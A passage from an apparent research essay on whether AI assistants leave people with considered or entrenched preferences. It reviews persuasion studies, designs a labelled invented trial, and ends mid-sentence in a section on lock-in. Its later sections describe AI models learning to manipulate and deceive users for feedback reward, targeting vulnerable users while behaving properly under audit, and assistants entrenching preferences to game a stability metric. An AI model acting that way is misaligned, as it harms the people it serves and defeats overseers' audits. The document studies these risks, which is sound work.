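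Some of these changes may have been sensible. People who had wanted a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. After five minutes, they thought as highly of its support as people who had chosen the AI did before trying it. Trying something and revising one's opinion of it is a normal way to form a considered preference. But in five minutes with an AI or a stranger, people learn little about whom they would be glad to have confided in when they look back after ten years.

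### If opposite changes both last

Suppose 200 people are undecided between the bus line and the parks, and an assistant argues for the bus line to a randomly chosen 100 of them and for the parks to the rest. A month later, 80 people in each group still prefer the option the assistant argued for.

The two groups had the same reasons, on average, before they talked to the AI. If those reasons favoured the bus for most people, then most of the 80 who now prefer the parks have a stable preference that their own reasons don't support. If the reasons favoured the parks, the same is true of most of the 80 who prefer the bus. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so someone who knew only that the preferences had lasted could not tell which group had gone wrong.

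Unequal persistence would be more informative. If 80 people stayed with the bus and only 30 with the parks, the ratio would be about 2.7 in favour of the bus. The bus might have suited these people better, or their neighbours might all have supported it and kept telling them so.

The argument assumes that a person's reasons support at most one of the two preferences. This won't always be true, since some people's reasons leave the choice open. The assumption is safer for beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which chatbots talked people into them, and the evidence can't support both believing a theory and rejecting it.

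The argument also requires that changes in both directions last, and the evidence for this from AI is thinner than it first appears. Teng's chatbot raised low ratings and lowered high ones, so it pushed nearly everyone towards the middle. A defender of the chatbot could say both changes were improvements, because people who had judged hastily heard the other side and became more moderate. To rule this out, researchers would have to take people who gave the same first rating and randomly choose which way the assistant pushed each of them. The issues in the 2025 persuasion study included both left-wing and right-wing positions, but a single average for retention doesn't show that changes in opinion lasted equally well in both directions.

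Yoon and Fong's experiment with random prices comes closer to supporting the argument, although it involved no AI. Each student saw a high or low price chosen at random, and the difference in what the two groups would pay was still there weeks later.

### Persuasion by good reasons

However, some of these people may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. If so, their new opinion may be better considered than the old one, and it lasts because they remember why they changed.

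Some evidence suggests that AI changes people's preferences partly by giving them information and arguments to consider. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested different instructions, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims across all the conversations as accurate. In the 2026 study, making the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human removed its advantage over the best debaters, and participants then felt that they had heard weaker arguments and learned less. Research on persuasion suggests that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, but the AI's effects faded no faster than the human persuaders' did.

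The quantity of information seems to have mattered more than its quality. In 2026, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the study's 13 groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were almost unable to notice false claims. The share of false claims they heard was nearly unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

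In the 2025 experiments, telling a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive, because telling one of them to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive. But if true and false claims persuade people about equally well, the fact that people were persuaded is weak evidence that they heard good reasons.

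A person can also hear only true claims and still not have weighed the matter. Someone given 37 facts in favour of a policy in 14 minutes has little time to think of any against it. Teng's chatbot raised mostly reasonable considerations. Someone who hears only about the harm done by the manager's favouritism has some reason to judge him more harshly, and someone who hears only about the pressure he was under has some reason to judge him less harshly. Both could repeat their reasons fluently two weeks later without having considered the two sets of reasons together.

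So the objection succeeds against the view that every opinion an AI changes is an implanted one. But persistence is a good test of which opinions people have considered only if opinions based on good reasons last longer than others. Comparing how long people keep their new opinions after accurate and inaccurate conversations would help test this.

### Would waiting separate them?

More hopefully, the large decay suggests that a researcher might be able to wait a year for most of an AI's influence to fade, then trust the preferences that remain.

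Suppose that an AI has changed the minds of a group of people, that half of them now have a considered preference, and that considered preferences last with probability 0.9. For the other half, we can treat the rough retention figures from the persuasion studies as probabilities, although an average shift is not really the same as the chance that one person keeps her view. After a month, 40% of the unconsidered preferences remain, so a preference that has lasted that long has a 69% chance of being considered. After ten months, only 15% remain, and the chance rises to 86%.

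Waiting to see whether a preference lasts is a useful test only if considered preferences do last, and they may not. Voters who spent a weekend deliberating in Dallas heard both sides, yet ten months later their average opinion had kept only about 15% to 30% of its changes on immigration, foreign policy and the economy. After a similar interval, people who had spent 14 minutes with a one-sided AI had kept 14% of their change. The two studies differ in country, issues and scales, and the Dallas figures don't allow for changes in the control group, so the similarity may be partly chance. But suppose considered changes last with probability 0.2 and unconsidered ones with probability 0.15. Most changes of both kinds would then disappear, and if the two kinds were equally common at the start, a preference that lasted would have only a 57% chance of being considered.

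The decay also depends on what happens between the two times people are asked. In the persuasion experiments, people had one or at most a few conversations about an issue, then went back to their usual news and friends. Someone who uses an assistant every week may hear the same slant again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

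A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that each conversation moves a person 10 points, that 40% of any shift survives for a month, and that she has one such conversation a month. Just before each new conversation, the shift that remains from all the earlier ones settles at

10 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points

If a researcher asked for her opinion at that point every month, she would give almost the same answer each time, even though each change was fading by more than half.

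## How can a study tell consolidation from entrenchment?

Asking the same question repeatedly won't distinguish a person who has made up her mind from one whose assistant nudges her once a month, because both can give almost the same answer every time. The researcher has to change something other than when she asks, such as which option the assistant favours, whether the person can consult it, what the person knows, or how hard it would be for her to choose differently.

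### Four tests

Each of these changes can serve as a test. The table gives the result we would expect if a preference has lasted because of consolidation, entrenchment, anchoring or lock-in.

| Test | Consolidation | Entrenchment | Anchoring | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomise the assistant's lean, or the option it names first | Groups end up choosing much the same | Groups stay apart, unless people dug in behind a view they already had | Groups stay apart, perhaps by less each time | Groups stay apart while people keep using the assistant or living with their first choice |
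| Ask again without the assistant | Same answer | Same answer | Mostly the same answer, with slow drift | Answers change if the assistant was hiding the alternatives |
| Offer a strong new reason and a weak one | The strong reason moves people and the weak one doesn't | Neither moves people | Both may move people | People may accept the strong reason and still not switch |
| Make alternatives easy to reach | Little change | Little change | Little change | Many people switch |

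Consolidation and entrenchment give the same result in two of the rows, and can also do so in the row on lean if people entrenched a view of their own. Only the reasons test should always separate them. The other tests still show whether the assistant supplied the preference and whether something outside the person is keeping it in place.

A computer should choose the lean at random. In the study by Teng and colleagues, the lean depended on each person's first rating. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is an early example of random assignment. Its participants got a liberal, conservative or neutral model, which the researchers had first checked with a political questionnaire. The neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative model and none for the liberal one.

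The option that an assistant names first may be arbitrary even if nobody has biased the assistant toward it. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), AI agents chose between products, and the order in which they saw the products affected the choices of 13 of 17 models, at least when the researchers had matched the options. These models usually favoured the product they saw second. A researcher should therefore shuffle the order in which the assistant reads the options as well as the order in which it presents them.

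The cleanest way to test whether answers hold up without the assistant is to let a random half of the participants consult it again at the retest and compare them with the rest. If answers hold up only when the assistant is available, the assistant may be keeping them in place. But people may also have forgotten their reasons, as the voters in Dallas may have done. Giving people the notes they wrote during the session would help separate the two explanations. If the notes alone bring back a participant's answer, she needed only a reminder. The notes will probably contain some of the assistant's phrasing, though, since the advice people wrote in the study by Rahman and colleagues did.

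A researcher can make alternatives easy to reach by refunding a fee, or just by showing people options they have stopped seeing. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants to be a nurse, and it then shows her only nursing jobs. The researcher could give her a list of all the jobs she qualifies for and offer to pay for retraining. If she switches, her old preference probably depended on what she could see or afford. That doesn't make it unreasonable, because the cost of retraining may have been one of her reasons. The researcher should therefore also ask at the start what she would choose if switching were free.

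### Strong reasons and weak ones

If a person has worked out what her reasons support, she holds her preference because of those reasons. New information that bears on them should weaken or reverse the preference, and other information gives her no reason to change it. If she keeps the preference whatever she learns, something other than reasons is keeping it stable. She probably had little reason for her answer to begin with if any new information changes it.

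A participant can pass without switching sides. The woman in the bus survey changed her answer after the news about diesel buses because she had come to care most about air quality. With her earlier priorities, the news would only have narrowed the bus line's lead, and she would have been right to stay with the bus. So a researcher needs to measure how strong a preference is before and after presenting each reason, for example by asking how much extra money for the parks would change the participant's mind. The strong reason should also concern something the participant has already said is important to her.

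Psychologists have varied the quality of arguments in experiments for decades. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students magazine advertisements with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or by ordinary people. The quality of the arguments influenced students more if they had a reason to care about the product, while the celebrity endorsement influenced them more if they didn't.

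*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled 38 such studies. In about half of them, researchers varied whether an issue would affect the participants, for instance by telling students that a new exam would begin at their university either soon or in ten years. Strong arguments moved students who had something at stake 0.31 standard deviations further than students who had nothing at stake, and weak arguments moved them 0.26 less. This is roughly what we would expect from people who weigh what they hear.

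When an issue touched people's values, by contrast, strong arguments had 0.28 standard deviations less effect than they did on people who cared less, and weak arguments had 0.58 less. This looks closer to entrenchment. But most of these studies compared people who already differed in how much they cared, so some other difference between them might explain the result. Someone who has thought about abortion for years may also have heard the strong argument before and found an answer to it, so a fair test has to use an argument that is new to her.

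The new reason also has to be a good one. Researchers in this area often call an argument strong if it makes most people in a pretest think favourable thoughts, so a fallacy that fools most people would count as strong. For a test of consolidation, I would require that the reason be true and bear on something the person had said she cared about. None of the measures that Johnson and Eagly pooled was taken at a later date, so they don't show how people respond to a new reason after living with a preference for six weeks.

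The effects may also be small. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 2,365-person replication of a classic experiment. Strong arguments worked better than weak ones, but the difference explained only about 3% of the variation in responses. People who enjoy thinking were not reliably more sensitive to argument strength, although the original study had found that they were. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then tried an improved procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites. This time people who enjoy thinking were more sensitive, but by much less than the study that introduced the procedure had reported.

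A study should give the strong and weak reasons to different people. In experiments on railways, renovation and health checks, *The paradox of argument strength* found that a strong argument persuaded people less when it came with clearly weak ones. Someone who heard both might look entrenched only because the weak reason had made the strong one less persuasive.

The closest test involving an AI concerns beliefs rather than preferences. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they found credible and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory with evidence lowered their confidence by 10.9 points on average. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Knowing in advance that the AI would try to change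 their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate.

People who called the theory very important to their view of the world still moved by 8.0 points when they heard evidence, though many researchers had thought such beliefs nearly immune to it. In a second experiment, people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated moved by only 1.4 points. A researcher who saw only that control group might have thought the beliefs were entrenched, when these people may just not have met a strong reason to change them yet. Going six weeks without a change of mind is a sign of entrenchment only if something happened in those weeks that ought to have changed it. Preferences may respond less to evidence than beliefs do, since facts can settle whether a plot took place but not whether to become a nurse.

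### An invented trial

The following trial and its numbers are invented. A computer divides 1,200 people into three equal groups to think about two plans, A and B. One group talks to an assistant that leans towards A, another talks to an assistant that leans towards B, and the third writes about the same questions alone. Everyone chooses a plan immediately afterwards and again six weeks later, when nobody has an assistant.

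| Group | Chose A after the session | Chose A six weeks later | Retest agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant leaning towards A | 65% | 62% | 90% |
| Assistant leaning towards B | 40% | 42% | 90% |
| Writing alone | 52% | 52% | 75% |

Judged by retest agreement, both assistants did well, beating writing by 15 points. But the groups were alike on average before the session, so the lean must have caused the 25-point gap between the two assistants' users afterward. Six weeks later, 20 of those points (80%) remained.

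The same figures show where the extra stability went. In the group whose assistant leaned towards A, 10% of people changed their answer and the share choosing A fell by 3 points. So 6.5% must have moved from A to B and 3.5% from B to A. Similar arithmetic for the other groups gives this breakdown:

| Group | A both times | B both times | Changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant leaning towards A | 58.5% | 31.5% | 10% |
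| Assistant leaning towards B | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Writing alone | 39.5% | 35.5% | 25% |

Compared with writing, each assistant made only the option it favoured more stable. The assistant that leaned towards A raised the share of people who stuck with A by 19 points and lowered the share who stuck with B by 4. The one that leaned towards B raised the share who stuck with B by 18.5 points and lowered the share who stuck with A by 3.5.

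We can also calculate the minimum share of people whose lasting preference was due to the assistant's lean. With one assistant, 58.5% of people choose A both times, and with the other, 54% choose B both times. Those shares add up to 112.5%, so at least 12.5% of people would have settled on A for six weeks with one assistant and on B for six weeks with the other. The true figure could be as high as 54%.

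If the assistants had helped people consolidate their own preferences, 54% of the first group and 52% of the second might have chosen A after the session and the same percentages six weeks later, again with 90% making the same choice both times. Both A and B would then have gained people who stuck with them, whichever assistant they had used. For example, if equal numbers had switched in each direction, 49% of the first group would have chosen A both times and 41% would have chosen B both times.

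Consolidation could also begin with a gap between the groups. Suppose 65% of one group and 40% of the other chose A after the session, but people then went home, thought about what the assistant had left out, and ended up at 54% and 52%. At least 11% of the first group and 12% of the second must have changed their answers, so agreement between the first and second answers could be at most 89% and 88%. With some ordinary wavering, it might be 80%. This outcome is much better than the one in the table, but it would look less stable on a single retest.

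The 20-point gap may remain because each assistant gave its users true and relevant facts, and people remember them. In that case, each group has heard only part of the case, and a researcher could supply the strong new reason by giving each group the best arguments the other heard. If the gap then closes, people were responding to reasons but had lacked some of them. If 18 of the 20 points remain, and people can't say what is wrong with the new arguments, entrenchment becomes the better explanation.

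At the end, the researcher should also tell all participants that a computer picked which way their assistant leaned. This gives them a reason to reconsider if they went along with the assistant because they thought it was impartial, but not if they relied on the facts they heard and those facts were accurate.

### Running the trial

Asking people twice isn't enough. Asking them before the session as well would show whether the lean moved them away from a view or gave them one they had lacked. But it might also make people stick to what they said, so it would be sensible to ask only a random half beforehand. Asking again at twelve weeks would show whether people who changed their minds by week six had settled. With three sets of answers after the session, the researcher could also use the three-wave method to separate error from real change, if its assumptions hold.

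Researchers should introduce the new reasons and the easier alternatives only after they have asked about the preference on its own for the last time, because both can change the preference they are meant to test. Even a weak reason may do this, since people who think about an argument and resist it can become more certain of their original view.

With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 13 to 27 points, which is enough to show that the lean had a lasting effect. Showing that an effect has gone takes a larger sample. If the gap at six weeks were only 2 points, the interval would run from about −5 to 9, so more than a third of the original 25 points might remain. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would require about 2,100 people per group.

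The reasons test also needs many participants. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether using an assistant made people less sensitive than writing did to the difference between a strong reason and a weak one. Half of each group hears the strong reason, which changes 30% of answers, and half hears the weak one, which changes 10%. With 200 people in each of the four sets, the researcher could reliably detect a change in this 20-point gap only if it was about 15 points or more. Real studies have similar limits. Most of the conditions in *Just the Facts* had about 130 to 160 people, and Costello and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points from the standard conversation, which is more than half of that conversation's effect. A change to the AI that they report as making no detectable difference may therefore still have had a moderate effect.

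Even modest dropout can ruin the comparison of stability. Suppose 60 of the 400 people in each group don't come back, and the figures in the table describe those who do. If we count the missing people as all unstable or all stable, agreement could be anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5% in the assistant group and from about 64% to 79% in the writing group. Those ranges overlap, so the assistants may not have made anyone more stable. The effect of the lean is a little safer, because the gap would still be 2 points even if every missing person had answered in the way that shrinks it most.

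People may also drop out of some groups more often than others. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people in the full conversation dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the effect hardly shrank. That assumption is cautious in a study of persuasion, but in a study of stability it would bias the result toward stability, because it would count every missing person as perfectly stable.

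At the retest, neither the participants nor anyone interviewing them should be thinking about the assistant. Participants who know the study is about stability may repeat themselves to look consistent, and an interviewer who knows which assistant a participant used may unintentionally prompt them. Researchers could give the six-week survey a different name, bury the choice among other questions and shuffle the options. Rahman and colleagues told participants their study was about giving advice. They also split their questionnaire into three versions and checked with 100 other people that the versions gave similar scores. A single choice between A and B is harder to disguise this way.

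People may also consult a chatbot at home. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) hid a word in their survey to catch participants who were using an outside chatbot. The writing group needs particular care, because ordinary writing software now often finishes people's sentences. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which writers who received slanted autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, few people realise that an AI is influencing them. Participants who are supposed to write alone should use a plain text box with suggestions turned off.

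### When both groups could be right

A lasting effect of the lean may not always be a bad sign, though the trial treats it as one. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A person's reasons then rule out the worse options and leave several that she could sensibly choose, and she just has to pick one. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks that many such options can be compared but are "on a par", which she takes to be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option, and her commitment gives her a new reason for it.

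A woman torn between nursing and law might commit to nursing after a good conversation with one assistant, or to law after an equally good conversation with the other, and be right to stay with whichever she chose. If everyone in the trial were like her, a 20-point gap could last for years without anybody having made a mistake.

I think this objection is correct, but it covers only people for whom the options really are close. A researcher can look for them before the session by asking how close the choice is and whether a small improvement to one option would settle it. Suppose 40% of participants are in this position. If the lean moved only them, a gap of 50 points among them would produce the overall gap of 20. Raz and Chang could accept that result. But if people who had a clear favourite by their own standards also differed by 15 points depending on their assistant, incomparability would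 not excuse that difference. Asking beforehand matters because an assistant could make the choice seem more or less close than it was.

The reasons test still applies to people who have committed themselves. Someone who chose nursing over law when the two were on a par should reconsider if she learns that a back injury will keep her from working on a ward. If she won't reconsider, her commitment has turned into entrenchment.

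The assistant's lean can also be a problem when the person has made no mistake. In both philosophers' accounts, the person settles the matter when her reasons don't. If the assistant's lean settled it and she didn't notice, she has an acceptable option but may not have chosen it herself. It would help to tell people about the lean and then ask whether they had realised that the choice was open. Someone who says "it was a toss-up and I'm happy with how it fell" is in a better position than someone who insists that law was never a serious possibility.

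### When the assistants share a bias

The opposite result can also mislead. Suppose a researcher compares two commercial assistants without giving them opposite leans, and their users choose the same plan equally often. The users' preferences might have consolidated, or both assistants might have pushed them in the same direction.

Assistants from different companies seem to have much in common. Aldahoul and colleagues put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five models from five other laboratories. A panel of three language models rated the answers, and all five models gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The five were nearly unanimous on subjects such as criminal justice reform and economic inequality. The researchers also tested three families of models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant.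 The models' answers were mostly near the political centre before this training, but all three families were close to the average strong Democrat after it. If assistants trained in such similar ways agree, their agreement is not much better evidence than a single assistant's answer.

Models that share a political lean don't always move people towards it. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models instructed to argue one side shifted voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models that had no such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said would matter. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), however, all three models favoured Joe Biden when they discussed the American election, and 24% of initially neutral participants moved to supporting him. Rahman and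 colleagues found that the shift in values was similar across their three models, but with only 50 people per model, their study could not reliably detect differences between models much smaller than the shifts themselves.

The invented trial deals with part of this problem by giving the assistants opposite leans on purpose and adding a group that has no assistant. If the two leans are equally strong, their effects cancel out in the average of the two groups, and any bias the assistants share is left over:

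shared effect = (62% + 42%) / 2 − 52% = 0

If the two groups had instead ended at 72% and 52%, they would still be 20 points apart, but the shared effect would be 10 points. Those 10 points might be a bias, or the assistants might have told people something useful that the writers didn't know. Giving the writers the same information afterwards would help show which. A trial like this measures what an assistant can do when someone sets it up to favor one side, so a researcher studying the effect of an ordinary product would need to add a group that uses one without special instructions.

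The calculation also assumes that the people who write alone are free of the bias. By late 2026 many of them will have used similar assistants for years, and some of what they write may have come from those assistants. All three groups could then share the bias, and the formula would still give zero. A researcher could look for strong reasons that neither the assistants nor the writers had mentioned, perhaps by asking people who had made the unpopular choice and lived with it.

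## Should AI systems be built to produce stable preferences?

Researchers use retest agreement to learn about people's preferences. A company could also use it to train an assistant, by asking users for their choice after a conversation, asking again a month later, and rewarding the assistant when the two answers match. This would probably be a mistake, because the assistant could earn the reward by making people more resistant to changing their minds instead of helping them think.

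Suppose two assistants each help 1,000 people choose between the bus line and the parks, and everyone leaves with the answer that suits them. One, the Questioner, brings up things people have missed. The other, the Closer, praises their choice and teaches them to dismiss anything they hear against it. During the month, the council announces a change to the bus route, which gives 200 of each assistant's users a good reason to change their answer.

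| | Questioner | Closer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed, of the 200 with a good reason to | 180 | 10 |
| Kept their answer, of the other 800 | 720 | 760 |
| Retest agreement | 74% | 95% |
| Ended with the answer their reasons support | 90% | 77% |

A company that trained on retest agreement would keep the Closer. Without the announcement the Closer would still win, by 95% to 90%.

There is some evidence that models learn such shortcuts in training. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. These models were rewarded for approval, but an assistant rewarded for stability might similarly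 learn to entrench preferences only in the users where this is easiest, and an audit of typical conversations would not detect it.

A company could also raise the score without affecting anyone's preferences. For example, replacing a 100-point slider with five buttons would make more answers match. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses 7,200 trials in which 240 people reported their beliefs, and finds that the reports often didn't change after feedback. People may have been slow to learn, or they may have used the study's slider coarsely.

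### Preferences that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that learns from reward. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. The AI looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns the most total reward.

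They add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how she judges what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. If the AI maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it, the total returns to zero on the second step and is positive from the third, so any AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Before his conversion, Bob would want the AI never to show him the theories, but afterwards he would want it always to show them.

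No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and the mathematics doesn't determine which set should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the AI had coaxed Bob into exercise that he hated at first and then loved, many people would approve.

Rewarding stability doesn't settle the question either. If Bob is first asked about his preferences after the AI has had time to convert him, his answers will match perfectly on a retest whether the AI always shows him conspiracies or never does. Asking him before the AI acts would protect the original Bob, but not a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist. In this model, that Bob recovers if the AI leaves him alone, so the AI would have to keep showing him conspiracies to keep his answers the same. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dean and Morgenstern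 as suggesting that systems should aim for stable preferences.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans helps only partly. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation, but it also leaves delayed harms out of the AI's planning. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A long horizon takes those harms into account but gives the AI time to benefit from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this long-horizon problem for settings where a single, permanent change of preferences is possible. If the person would give higher rewards on average after the change than she ever could without it, an AI that maximises reward as she experiences it will cause the change, given a long enough horizon.

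Choosing how long to wait before a retest involves a similar trade-off. A company that waited a year would no longer reward persuasion that fades in a month, but would then reward an assistant that repeated its message all year.

### The earlier self or the later one

If stability can't be the goal, the AI needs another rule for what to do when a person's preferences change, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules.

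| Objective | Which preferences judge the AI's actions | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reward | The ones the person starts with | Can lock her in |
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the ones she has then | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with | Lets the AI shape its own judge |
| Natural shifts | The ones she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
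| Constrained real-time | The ones she has at each moment, with no AI influence on them allowed | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have; all must rate the AI at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

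The earliest preference can be a bad guide, though following it is sometimes what the person asked for. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. Derek longs to be a poet, but being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it after he has come to hate it. It will have changed his preferences, even though an AI that ignores later preferences would seem to have no motive to change them.

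Following the latest preference respects what people learn, but gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate them. Under this objective, called final reward, even an AI that plans only one step ahead will convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can win them over by flattering them or leaving things out.

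An average seems like a fair compromise, and Pettigrew's weighting of past, present and future selves is a careful version of it. He was writing about people who make their own choices, however. An AI that can change a person can also change who goes into the average. Suppose it shows Bob ten conspiracies. He is his original self for the first and a conspiracy theorist for the other nine. The original Bob values the whole series at −1,000, and each converted Bob values it at +1,000, so with equal weights the average is

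(−1,000 + 9 × 1,000) / 10 = +800

If doing nothing is worth zero, the AI should convert him. The original Bob could prevent this only if he had at least half of the total weight, and he could then also block the exercise.

Keswani and colleagues think the answer depends on why a person's preferences changed. If the people in their kidney study simplified their decisions because they were tired, an AI should follow their earlier choices, which took more into account. If they were still working out what they thought, it should follow the later ones. People whose preferences haven't formed yet need to see more cases before an AI learns from them. If someone's answers vary because she weighs each case in detail, the AI could use her current preferences and show her where she has contradicted herself. Engineers already have methods that give recent choices more weight and others that tolerate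 noisy answers, but they need to know why the answers changed before they can choose a method.

### Endorsement on looking back

Perhaps the person herself should judge, once she has seen how things turned out. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to remove it. One of their requirements is *reflective endorsement*:

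D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, including how the person's preferences changed, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D measures her dissatisfaction on looking back, which is high if she would now prefer another option that was readily available. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. The rule counts against an assistant that pleases people in ways they later regret. It also allows things that are unpleasant at the time, such as a hard course that a student is later glad she took.

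The obvious objection is that the AI may have turned the person into someone who endorses the outcome. Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with how things went, so D is zero, but his approval is no more reassuring than that of Paul's vampires.

As with stability, a person's endorsement of an assistant is evidence that it helped her only if she would have been less likely to endorse one that manipulated her. One reason to doubt that she would have been is that participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) rated manipulative and neutral agents about equally well. Noticing what an assistant is doing may not be enough to protect her either. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) could tell that an AI was tailoring its replies to their circumstances, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's.

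Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone. They add four other requirements:

- The assistant shouldn't set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- It should change her preferences only so much in total, and only so fast, compared with some baseline.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

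The requirement about facts would probably protect Bob, since conspiracy theories are mostly false. It wouldn't help someone whom an assistant had steered into nursing using only true statements. She would have to rely on the limit on influence, which restricts the size of a change regardless of its quality. An assistant could stay within the limit by manipulating her slowly, while a good teacher might exceed it in a term. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline has to vary. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

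The paper's formula for influence also misses some cases, because it compares only the average preferences that people have with the assistant and without it. Suppose everyone would otherwise have stayed undecided between nursing and law. An assistant that talked a random half of them into nursing and the other half into law could leave the average unchanged, and would appear to have influenced nobody. Comparing the full spread of preferences would reveal the influence. The paper offers its mathematics as a sketch, so this change corrects the formula more than it refutes it.

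Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. The criticism is fair, but ParetoUD takes the earlier self's preferences into account, which reflective endorsement does not. A compromise would be to ask people at the start what kinds of change they would welcome, then ask whether they endorse the changes after they have spent some time without the assistant and seen a full account of what it did.

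### Assistants that learn from the people they influence

An assistant can keep someone's preferences from changing even if nobody gave it that goal. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that what a user asks for next may partly reflect what the assistant told her before. If the assistant learns her preferences from her requests, some of what it learns may be the effect of its own earlier answers.

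Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related effect. Each user has values that circumstances pull in one direction, as she learns what works in a changing world. Her assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, which is a running average of the values she used to have. If the world changes at a steady rate, she ends up behind it by

(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps

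where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from the world. With the paper's default settings for λ and w (0.1 and 0.05), a user whom the assistant doesn't influence is 20 steps behind. At the default pull of 0.1 she is 40 steps behind, and at 0.5 she is 120 behind.

In all three cases the assistant's picture of her is only 10 steps out of date. She would find it understood her equally well whether it had held her back a lot or not at all, and she would have no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The assistant holds her back less if it updates faster. If λ rises to 0.5, a pull of 0.1 leaves her 24 steps behind instead of 40.

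The model rests on the contestable assumption that circumstances determine which values work best and that falling behind is a loss. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim, and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. They also find that when the world changes slowly or not at all, a strong pull mainly gives people consistency.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about whole populations. It uses "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that the bus line is good value. The next version of the chatbot learns from conversations like hers and tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own. She grows more confident, and the chatbot learns from that as well.

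In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

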